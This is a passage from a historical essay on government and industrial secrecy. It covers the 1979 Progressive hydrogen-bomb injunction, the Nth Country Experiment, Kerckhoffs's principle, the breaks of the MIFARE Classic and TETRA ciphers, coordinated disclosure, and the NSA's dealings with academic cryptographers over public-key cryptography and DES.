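In 1997 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan examined government secrecy as a whole. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose content and extent the public cannot know. About three million officials and employees of private companies could classify information, and in 1995 they did so an estimated 3.6 million times. Government vaults held more than 1.5 billion classified pages over 25 years old. The commission accepted that some secrets save lives, but thought the government would protect those better if it kept fewer secrets.

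Most of these findings concern ordinary classification, which the commission found had no basis in statute. It recommended a law and pointed out that atomic energy already had one. The radiation experiments suggest that having a law is not enough. The commission's proposed law would have differed greatly from the Atomic Energy Act. It would have required officials to weigh the benefits of disclosure, leave information unclassified when there was significant doubt, and normally release classified information after ten years. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations "never happened".

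### What secrecy may have delayed

Defenders of atomic secrecy can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Holloway's estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union two or three years gives them some support, since it implies that keeping the stolen secrets safe would have delayed the Soviet program. Another country could also have lost months to failed work because the Smyth Report omitted facts such as the effect of xenon.

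Smyth doubted that the delay mattered. He thought other countries had learned the most important fact, that a bomb could work, from Hiroshima. He believed more secrecy might have delayed them by a few months, or even a year or two, but by 1962 this no longer seemed very important. He also pointed to the speed of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but that is weak evidence of how secrecy affected smaller countries.

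Secrecy probably had more effect on countries with fewer experts, for the reason Shevlane and Dafoe give, but its effect is hard to isolate because the Act of 1946 also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. In the 1970s several American students, most famously John Aristotle Phillips at Princeton, tried to show that they could design nuclear weapons from published information, because they wanted governments to guard the materials better. Like the Pennsylvania physicists, they all agreed to censor their own work.

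## The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb article of 1979

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to withhold an article by a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, on the general principle of the hydrogen bomb. The government sued to stop publication and won an injunction that lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed much the same information.

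### How Morland put it together

Morland had a degree in economics, had flown for the Air Force, and had never held a clearance for nuclear weapons information. In *The H-Bomb Case Revisited*, Lueders traces the article to April 1978, when Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, debated an Energy Department official in Indiana. Afterwards, Day said he would like to tour the country's nuclear weapons factories, and to his surprise the official agreed. Day found Morland, an activist who gave slide shows on nuclear weapons, and they decided that Morland would take the tours and look for the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

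For about six months Morland read published material, visited plants and questioned employees, usually telling them who he was. A review in The Christian Science Monitor credits his success partly to "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists". His success therefore doesn't show that a reader could have found the idea in a library. Experts' reactions may have confirmed his guesses, and Parsons suspected the same had happened with the Pennsylvania physicists.

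Morland (2005) calls himself "a nuclear weapons abolitionist". According to Lueders, he objected to the secret because it gave officials a pretext for withholding other information about nuclear weapons. If an amateur could discover the secret, Morland could argue that secrecy did more to keep citizens out of the debate than to stop foreign governments.

### The injunction

On 27 February 1979, Day sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. Erwin Knoll, the editor, told them he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily find what they described as perhaps the country's most important secret. The magazine refused to change the article, and the government sued on 8 March.

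The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had leaked or classified the information, since such data is born secret. The government also argued that facts from public sources could become secret when someone combined them.

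Judge Robert Warren set out his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). American courts are very reluctant to impose prior restraint, the legal term for stopping a publication in advance. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested an exception for information such as troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

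Warren found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires advanced industry and many skilled people, but he thought the ideas might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who failed to take full account of how neutrons multiply over many rounds of fission. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a year, although the point now seems elementary.

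The judge's main argument compared two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, but the error could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference a "disparity of risk".

By this argument, an injunction is justified when *p* × *H* > *S*, where *p* is the probability that publication causes a nuclear catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, *H* is the harm of that catastrophe, and *S* is the harm of censorship. If *H* is a hundred million times *S*, the injunction is justified whenever *p* is more than one in a hundred million. A judge who did not estimate *p* could use this reasoning to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons, and Warren did not estimate it. He wrote in his opinion that the article "could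 possibly" help another country, but in his formal findings that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Brennan had warned against restraining the press over what "could" or "might" happen.

Warren tried to avoid ruling by offering to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and media representatives, to negotiate the deletions. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested this. Its founders had said in 1945 that there was no secret to keep, but it now urged the magazine to consider the damage the article might do. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report of the time from Papers Past, describes Warren's offer as a "last-minute plea for the voluntary censorship of secret material". The offer failed, and he issued the injunction on 26 March.

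### Bethe and Kidder

Warren relied heavily on a sworn statement by Hans Bethe, by then a Nobel laureate. Bethe said the article described ideas missing from the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol, of the government's Argonne laboratory, argued on the magazine's behalf that any competent physicist could work out the principle from published sources. Warren decided against appointing independent experts because he thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. Neither side's scientists faced cross-examination.

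Two of them argued the question in private. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California who supported the magazine, wrote to Bethe in April. The court never saw their ten letters, some of which were classified, and Morland published them only in 2002, as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*.

Kidder sent Bethe several published articles that he thought revealed the principle when read together. They agreed on what each article contained, but Bethe doubted that anyone would combine them. He wrote that a reader would have to be "very astute" and that the most creative scientists "do not usually read very much". Kidder replied that a government interested in hydrogen bombs would have a competent team search the literature, and he put the team's chance of missing the answer at nil. He argued that if the secret was as vital as cabinet members had sworn, nobody would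 search for it amateurishly.

Bethe's best evidence was France, which had excellent physicists and wanted a hydrogen bomb, but by his account took ten years between its first atomic bomb and its first hydrogen bomb (actually about eight, since its first atomic test was in 1960). Kidder answered that many technical and political difficulties could explain the delay. The House Committee on Government Operations cites an observation that the gap had tended to shrink from one country to the next, with France the exception, so Bethe was generalising from an unusually slow case.

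He worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea on their own. He also pointed out that their citizens could not have toured American weapons plants as Morland had. The point about the tours is a good objection to the claim that Morland's success proved the secret was already public, but it does not answer Kidder, who based his argument only on the published articles.

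Kidder also thought the idea was only a small part of the problem, because a country would need a series of nuclear tests to develop a reliable hydrogen bomb and might face sanctions or even military attack. Bethe accepted that developing a bomb took much more than the idea, but said he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line for as long as possible.

Bethe wrote in a final handwritten note that Kidder was right about two of the articles. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had already been public. Bethe may have meant less, because Kidder's previous letter had made only narrow corrections about those articles, and Bethe still disagreed with him about France in the same note.

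The government's own staff had doubts too. In November 1977 Livermore's classification officer warned Washington that scientists in several countries seemed to know an important part of the idea, and asked whether staying silent had any real advantage. Kidder tried to get this letter to Bethe, who eventually called it relevant but "a slow leak rather than a blow-out". The letter stayed secret until 2001, so that comparison could not be tested at a public hearing during the case.

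### The library shelf and the Hansen letter

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a highly sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It had been available to the public since July 1975, according to *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of Congress. Nobody had recorded who read or copied it. Between 1971 and 1976 the government had hurriedly declassified nearly 1.5 million documents, and some of the reviewers did not understand the subject. A second GAO report, *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), found that officials had mistakenly released about 6 percent of the documents in one group that was rechecked. At that rate they would have released some 90,000 documents by mistake across the whole programme, though the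 group may not have been typical.

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused in June because he did not think an official's mistake put a document in the public domain. That may be a reasonable legal rule, but it could not undo the disclosure if a foreign visitor had already copied the report.

The case also attracted Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had held a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Energy Department classified. On 27 August he sent a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. According to the House Committee, it disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. Hansen had not seen the article, but he knew that Morland had succeeded, and he had read a letter by Argonne scientists about the case,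 so his rediscovery was not wholly independent.

The Energy Department told the recipients that Hansen's letter was classified, and on 15 September the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley. The *Madison Press Connection*, which was not bound by the order, printed the letter the next day. On 17 September the government dropped both cases, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

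### Confirmation by objection

By going to court, the government revealed that Morland was broadly right. Its usual policy was not to comment on such articles, but Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore publicly that the article correctly described the general principles, and a government consultant swore that it went further than any other publication. The Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that these statements gave away secrets, and the government classified their complaint.

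A calculation shows how much an objection can reveal. Suppose a foreign physicist thinks an amateur's account has a 5% chance of being right, and that officials object to nine in ten correct accounts but only one in ten wrong ones. An objection raises the chance to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

The chance that the account is correct rises much further if a sworn statement confirms it. Under the same policy, silence also reveals something, since it lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Officials reveal nothing only if they treat right and wrong accounts alike, which in practice means objecting to all of them or to none.

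Bethe admitted to Kidder that the attention drawn to the article might encourage other countries, but he thought it would be intolerable for the government to have to permit publication of major military secrets for that reason. Kidder replied that if the government lost because the secret was already public, it would have done better to say nothing and let the magazine publish. Both had a point. Objecting makes sense only if it is likely to stop publication for long enough to outweigh what the objection confirms. In this case, the government delayed publication by six months but revealed to every interested government that a man with a degree in economics had found the answer.

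### What the courts left undecided

The government's withdrawal ended the case before any higher court could rule, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979. The case left unsettled whether the Atomic Energy Act covers original work by someone with no ties to the government, whether a person can create a secret by combining public facts, and whether the Constitution allows an injunction in such a case. The Act refers to communicating, transmitting or disclosing, and does not mention publication, but Warren had held that these words include printing something in a magazine.

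Parker (2009) says in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent for decisions about classification. The House Committee thought the opinion's value as a precedent was unclear. It is a trial court's opinion, so other judges may cite it but do not have to follow it.

The Energy Department told Congress that the Act had worked, since the department had obtained court orders in both cases. Representative Paul McCloskey objected, "It didn't suppress the information." A department lawyer conceded, when asked, that it "may very well be true" that the threat of the law was more useful than the law itself. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone. Meanwhile, Livermore had investigated Hugh DeWitt, a physicist who had given evidence for the magazine, partly over classified information in one of his statements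 to the court.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Morland's tours and interviews make it hard to tell how much a person could have learned from public writing alone. The Livermore laboratory had tested this for the atomic bomb in the 1960s, when American officials worried about which country would be next, or "Nth", to build one. National Security Archive (2025) describes the experiment from newly declassified records. In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" that would give a small country some influence abroad. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year.

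The physicists could use only unclassified literature, though they had the laboratory's computers for calculations. They worked apart from the weapons staff and communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". These restrictions made the experiment a fairer test of the open literature than Morland's article or the Pennsylvania textbook. The isolation was not perfect, because the physicists themselves reported possible leaks at the laboratory. They also needed clearances to read their own work, since any design they produced would be born secret.

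The physicists finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory judged the design a success, and a weapons designer there later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton warned State Department colleagues that the result had serious implications for arms control.

It tested only the design, and nobody built the bomb or produced the plutonium for it. The report assumed that the country would already have explosives plants and workshops, and put the cost of a plutonium complex at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. A design that looks sound on paper may also fail when built by engineers who have never made anything like it. James Frank, who edited the report, did not think that just any three physicists could have done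 the work, because the laboratory recruited selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which Smyth considered the most important fact. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes Groves's similar testimony in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb "went off".

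### Public parts and the skill to combine them

A secret that someone can assemble from public information is weakly protected, because the authorities cannot withdraw the information and do not know who is collecting it. The same weakness reappeared in 2026, when outsiders reconstructed quantum circuits that Google had withheld. But such reconstruction takes skill. Warren stressed that Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant and ask the right questions. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded.

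As with the first Soviet bomb, how long secrecy delays a country depends on whether it is waiting for a design or for materials. Withholding the design of an atomic bomb might not delay a country that still needs years to produce plutonium. But a country that already has atomic bombs has the materials, so the missing idea could be what holds it back. Bethe's case for secrecy was therefore stronger for the hydrogen bomb than the Nth Country result might suggest. However, the Nth Country experimenters saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, which supports Kidder's view that the idea alone would not bring a country much closer to building one.

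When the Energy Department released the Nth Country report in 1995, it removed the entire list of unclassified works that the physicists had read. Anyone could still read those works, but a new team would have to find out for itself which ones mattered.

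## Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

Bethe and Kidder disagreed about whether a foreign government could work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published articles. Cryptographers usually avoid this kind of argument by assuming that the enemy already knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. The rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about the French army's ciphers in 1883.

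### The enemy knows the system

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. At the time, the army relied on a code dictionary. If many officers carried a copy, the enemy might capture one in any battle, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could use it.

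Some experts thought a weak cipher was good enough, because most orders mattered for only three or four hours and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town might matter for much longer, and that an enemy who found a key could instantly read everything else sent with it. He thought users must be able to change the key, but doubted that armies would manage to do so regularly during a long campaign.

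Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach the cipher openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it, because officers who had learned codebreaking would make fewer mistakes. The War Ministry had recently received a coded telegram while the official who held the key was away. A staff officer read it without the key in a few hours.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the rule its modern form in 1949, when he assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic but realistic in the long run. He answered the objection that an enemy often doesn't know the system by saying that the choice of system can be counted as part of the key. Suppose an army secretly picks one of 1,000 ciphers. An enemy who has to try them all must do 1,000 times as much work, but ten more bits of key would multiply the work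 by 1,024, and the army could change those bits the next day.

Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that Kerckhoffs's principle only requires designers to treat a cipher's method as public while they are creating it. It does not oblige anyone to publish the cipher. Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

### A million transit cards

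A cipher's method is hard to keep secret because designers, manufacturers and repair staff all need to know something about it. If 1,000 people know it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can also buy and take apart a device that contains the cipher.

Suppose a city issues a million transit cards, each with its own key. A thief who extracts one key can copy one card, and the operator blocks that card and replaces it for €3. If someone publishes the cipher and it is strong, a thief still needs each card's key, and the operator has nothing to replace. But if the cipher is weak and the operator was relying on its secrecy, all the cards are at risk at once. Replacing them costs €3 million, plus the cost of new readers. At 5,000 cards a day, it takes 200 days, and the gates must keep accepting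 the old cards until then.

The example depends on each card having its own key. If all the cards share one, a single leaked key exposes the whole system, though the operator may be able to load a new key without replacing the chips.

Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether a cipher is strong. A large number of possible keys does not guarantee strength. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, more than a modern cipher with an 80-bit key. Yet a reader can solve it by counting letters, since E is usually the most common, and Shannon calculated that about 30 letters are normally enough to determine the message. He also proved that perfect secrecy is possible but requires as many possible keys as possible messages, which is rarely practical. Nobody has such a proof for ordinary ciphers, so cryptographers trust a cipher only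 after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it.

### MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, had been on the market since the mid-1990s. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) reports that about 200 million were in use, including London's Oyster card and the new Dutch transit card. NXP kept the card's cipher, CRYPTO1, secret.

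Two teams uncovered the cipher in different ways. Nohl, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, reconstructed it from images of the chip's circuits, a method commonly thought too expensive. Garcia's team, at Radboud University in Nijmegen, left the chip intact. They built a device for about €40 that imitated a card, then changed its messages one bit at a time and watched whether the reader's response changed.

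CRYPTO1's 48-bit key was already short, and a design flaw made the cipher much weaker. It computed each bit of output from only the odd-numbered positions of its 48-bit internal state, so an attacker could work on the two halves of the state almost separately. Two searches through 2²⁴ values are about eight million times faster than one search through 2⁴⁸. After one or two attempts to log in to a genuine reader, Garcia and colleagues could calculate the key in less than a second on an ordinary computer. They could then clone a card or restore it to an earlier state. They noted that the damage would depend on the rest of the system, since transit companies also had central computers that looked for fraud.

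Radboud announced the flaw in March 2008, and NXP went to court to stop the paper. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), the company argued that publication would make it easy to break into buildings and travel without paying. In July the judge refused to block the paper. UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) quotes a report of the ruling, under which speech may be limited only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society". This test was much stricter than the one Judge Warren had applied to the hydrogen bomb article, though the possible harm was also much smaller.

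An NXP director told reporters it was a shame that the paper would appear before the company had time to add security measures (DutchNews.nl, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008). His complaint was reasonable, because seven months is a short time to replace cards and readers worldwide. Replacing them took far longer, and the MIFARE Classic was still the world's most widely deployed contactless smartcard in 2015, according to Meijer and Verdult's *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*.

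### TETRA

The stakes were higher with TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced in 1995. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 120 countries use it. ETSI published most of the standard but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, describe how they extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. Buyers of the cipher TEA1 believed they had an 80-bit key, but the cipher compressed it to 32 bits before using it, which left about 4.3 billion possibilities. The researchers tried them all in 52 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At the same speed, a search through all 80-bit keys would take about 460 million years.

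ETSI had kept TEA1 secret for more than two decades, and the weakness was deliberate. In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, says the designers shortened the key to satisfy export controls and had help from "some government authorities". Manufacturers knew about the short key, but customers had no reliable way to find out. Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been secure 25 years earlier. That is doubtful, because a machine testing only 100,000 keys a second would have tried every possible key in 12 hours.

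Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, who had received two of the ciphers from an anonymous source, had also noticed the weakness but did not intend to publish. Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments probably had the specification too. If so, the secrecy mainly hid the weakness from the people who relied on the radios.

Murgatroyd objected that the other flaws were in the published protocol and had nothing to do with the secret ciphers. He was partly right. Anyone with the public documents could have discovered one of the most serious flaws, which let an attacker make a radio reuse old encryption, but nobody reported it for decades. Publishing a protocol helps only if people examine it, and the researchers suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged people from trying. But two other flaws, in how radios hide their identities and agree on keys, became visible only once the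 researchers had the secret algorithms.

ETSI first responded by amending the standard and creating three new ciphers, which it also kept secret. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments strongly recommended the secrecy and that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security". A few months later his committee changed its mind, and ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all the ciphers, old and new, because public scrutiny lets designers find and fix flaws before a system is in wide use. Cryptographers soon began publishing analyses such as *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

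Murgatroyd had also advised users who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption as a second layer. In August 2025 the same researchers reported on one popular version of that layer, which was also secret. According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, this version reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits, again apparently for export, and customers had not received a clear explanation.

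### When obscurity helps

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons for AI from computer security. They accept that hiding a good design can make an attacker's job harder, but object to relying on it. An attacker who has to reconstruct a cipher first loses time, and the design of CRYPTO1 stayed out of public view for over a decade and that of TEA1 for over two decades. Secrecy may be worth having as one layer on top of a strong cipher.

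Intelligence agencies have the best case for keeping ciphers secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, still uses classified ciphers for some of the most sensitive communications. Skipjack, an NSA cipher from the 1980s, was once classified. The NSA employs many mathematicians who can attack a new cipher before anyone uses it, and it controls who receives the equipment. Secrecy also hides its design methods from rival agencies.

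This works best when the reviewers and the users have the same interests. TETRA's designers were expert cryptographers, some of them from governments, but they approved a 32-bit key for other people's radios. Murgatroyd had a similar problem when the researchers found that an internal table in TEA3, another of the ciphers, contained one value twice and lacked another. British government cryptographers assured him that this was not a weakness, and Zetter replied that they would naturally say so. Gregor Leander, an academic at Bochum, later examined the table and also saw no way to exploit it. The government cryptographers may well have been right, but Leander's independent check gave users more reason to believe them.

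In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson examined when openness helps, using a standard model of large programs in which flaws become harder to find in proportion to the time already spent testing. For example, after defenders have tested an open system for 1,000 hours, an attacker might need another 1,000 hours on average to find a flaw. If secrecy makes everyone ten times slower, the defenders' 1,000 hours achieve only as much as 100 hours of open testing, which leaves flaws that an attacker could find in 100 hours if the system were open. But the attacker is also ten times slower, and so still needs 1,000 hours.

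Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that this result caused consternation because people took it to mean that open systems are never better. He meant it as a starting point for finding what breaks the equivalence. In his example, secrecy helps the defender if it slows attackers but not the company's own testers, who can see the design; an attacker then needs 10,000 hours. The attacker needs only 100 hours if secrecy instead slows honest researchers but not attackers who have stolen the specification. TETRA seems closer to the second case.

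In 2004, the law professor Peter Swire proposed another model for weighing how much disclosure would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. He argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. A covered pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it. Secrecy loses value when attackers can try often, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Disclosure therefore helps attackers more when they have few chances to learn for themselves and when defenders could do little with the information, as with the route of a military convoy. A transit card is almost the opposite case, because anyone can experiment on one at home as often as they like.

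### Coordinated disclosure

Kerckhoffs's principle covers what designers should assume, but not what someone who discovers a flaw should do. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers shared flaws through online magazines and email lists such as Bugtraq. Many favoured full disclosure, which means immediately publishing everything about an attack. They complained that companies ignored private reports or took months to act on them, and that only publicity made companies act. Companies answered that publication gave criminals the means to attack before customers could protect themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed published attack code for contributing to that year's destructive computer worms.

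Both complaints were reasonable, and a compromise called coordinated disclosure addresses them. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that passed reports to companies, adopted a standard delay of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, later chose 90 days. Many companies now pay rewards for reports. As Hall and colleagues explain, publication still matters after the fix because it informs everyone affected and teaches other designers what to avoid.

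The delay before publishing a flaw needs a limit. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the same flaw. If the company needs a year to fix it, the chance that an attacker finds it before the fix is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Immediate publication would make it close to certain that an attacker knows of the flaw before the fix, so waiting is better. But if the company does nothing for ten years, the chance rises to about 91%, and customers don't know during that time that they should protect themselves.

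The TETRA researchers followed this procedure. They informed the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre in December 2021 and agreed to wait a year, then extended the delay so that manufacturers could distribute updates. They published in August 2023, but held back the details of one algorithm until that December. They had insisted from the start on eventually publishing everything, whereas the physicists of 1940 agreed to wait without knowing for how long.

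Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw and that the finder knows whom to tell. This is usually true of a bug in one company's software, but it was only partly true of TETRA. Manufacturers could update many radios against the attack that reused old encryption, but nobody could repair TEA1 and keep it compatible with existing equipment. Its users had to move their whole network to a different cipher or add another layer of encryption, and many could not easily do either. With fission, there was nobody to notify, because the number of neutrons uranium releases is a physical property that nobody can change.

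## Academic cryptographers and the NSA, 1975 to 1985

In the mid-1970s Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, asked the NSA which areas of cryptography he should avoid, but the agency's staff would not tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Hellman and other academics went on publishing. Over the next decade the NSA tried several ways of limiting what they published, including a voluntary review of research papers, similar to the physicists' arrangement of 1940.

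### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by sending it with a courier. That was practical for an army, but not for a bank with thousands of customers. Giving every pair among 1,000 people its own key takes 499,500 keys. In public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore write to each other securely, and 1,000 people need only 1,000 pairs of keys.

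Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie published the idea in 1976, along with a way for two people to agree on a secret while others listen. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15 and sends Alice the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, their shared secret, because both have in effect calculated 5⁹⁰. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 must work out the secret powers, which is easy with 23 but was far beyond any computer of the time with a prime number hundreds of digits long.

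In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invented RSA, a full public-key cipher that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. After *Scientific American* described RSA that August, 7,000 people wrote to request the technical report.

The NSA's internal history of the period, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, attributes governments' earlier near-monopoly on cryptography to the resources that serious work required, which only they could marshal. Public-key methods removed one of governments' main advantages, since a company no longer needed couriers to deliver keys. The methods were also published, so any competent programmer could try them.

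### What GCHQ already knew

Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* recounts that James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had secretly devised both methods first, by 1974. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, but they found a way within about a month. That October an NSA official titled his damage assessment "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

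When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented the technique, Ellis replied, "that is what you did". GCHQ did not admit that it had been first until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The secrecy kept the idea from outsiders for about three years, and for the next 21 it mainly concealed who had been first and deprived the three inventors of credit.

GCHQ's secrecy probably hurt the public more through missed uses. Hellman wanted to protect the commercial computer networks he expected. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that the NSA was not yet considering this problem when Bobby Inman, who became its director in July 1977, went to California to ask academics why they cared about cryptography. The agencies had a solution but apparently did not see how many people would need it. Publication in 1974 might have brought it into use a few years earlier, though computers were still slow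 and, as Inman later found, few people wanted to buy encryption.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The US government also wanted a cipher for its own unclassified data, and the National Bureau of Standards asked for proposals in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted a cipher that grew out of a bank's request to protect messages sent by cash machines. The bureau adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

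DES encrypts 64 bits of a message at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the bits with part of the key, passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, and without them an attacker could find the key with simple algebra.

The bureau published the whole cipher, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, but not the reasons for its design. Outsiders worried about the key length and the contents of the S-boxes.

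IBM's original version of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). During the design of DES, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, which left about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gives the estimates from a workshop in August 1976. National Bureau of Standards officials said their existing machines would take 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special machine costing $10–12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

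A machine that could try every 56-bit key in a day would have to test about 830 billion keys a second. It could try every 48-bit key in under six minutes, but would need more than eight months for a 64-bit key. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA wanted a cipher strong enough to protect against competitors, though not against a country making "a dedicated effort". The critics were therefore right that 56 bits was a deliberate compromise.

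The S-boxes were harder to judge. At a second workshop, in September 1977, IBM declined to share all its design criteria, saying the NSA had asked it not to. Critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. The Senate committee investigated and concluded that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Its full study was classified, so readers could not check the conclusion.

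### Differential cryptanalysis

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the S-box design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

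The technique works by comparing two messages. Before each S-box, DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker who does not know the key cannot tell what enters the S-box. But the difference between two messages survives, because the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

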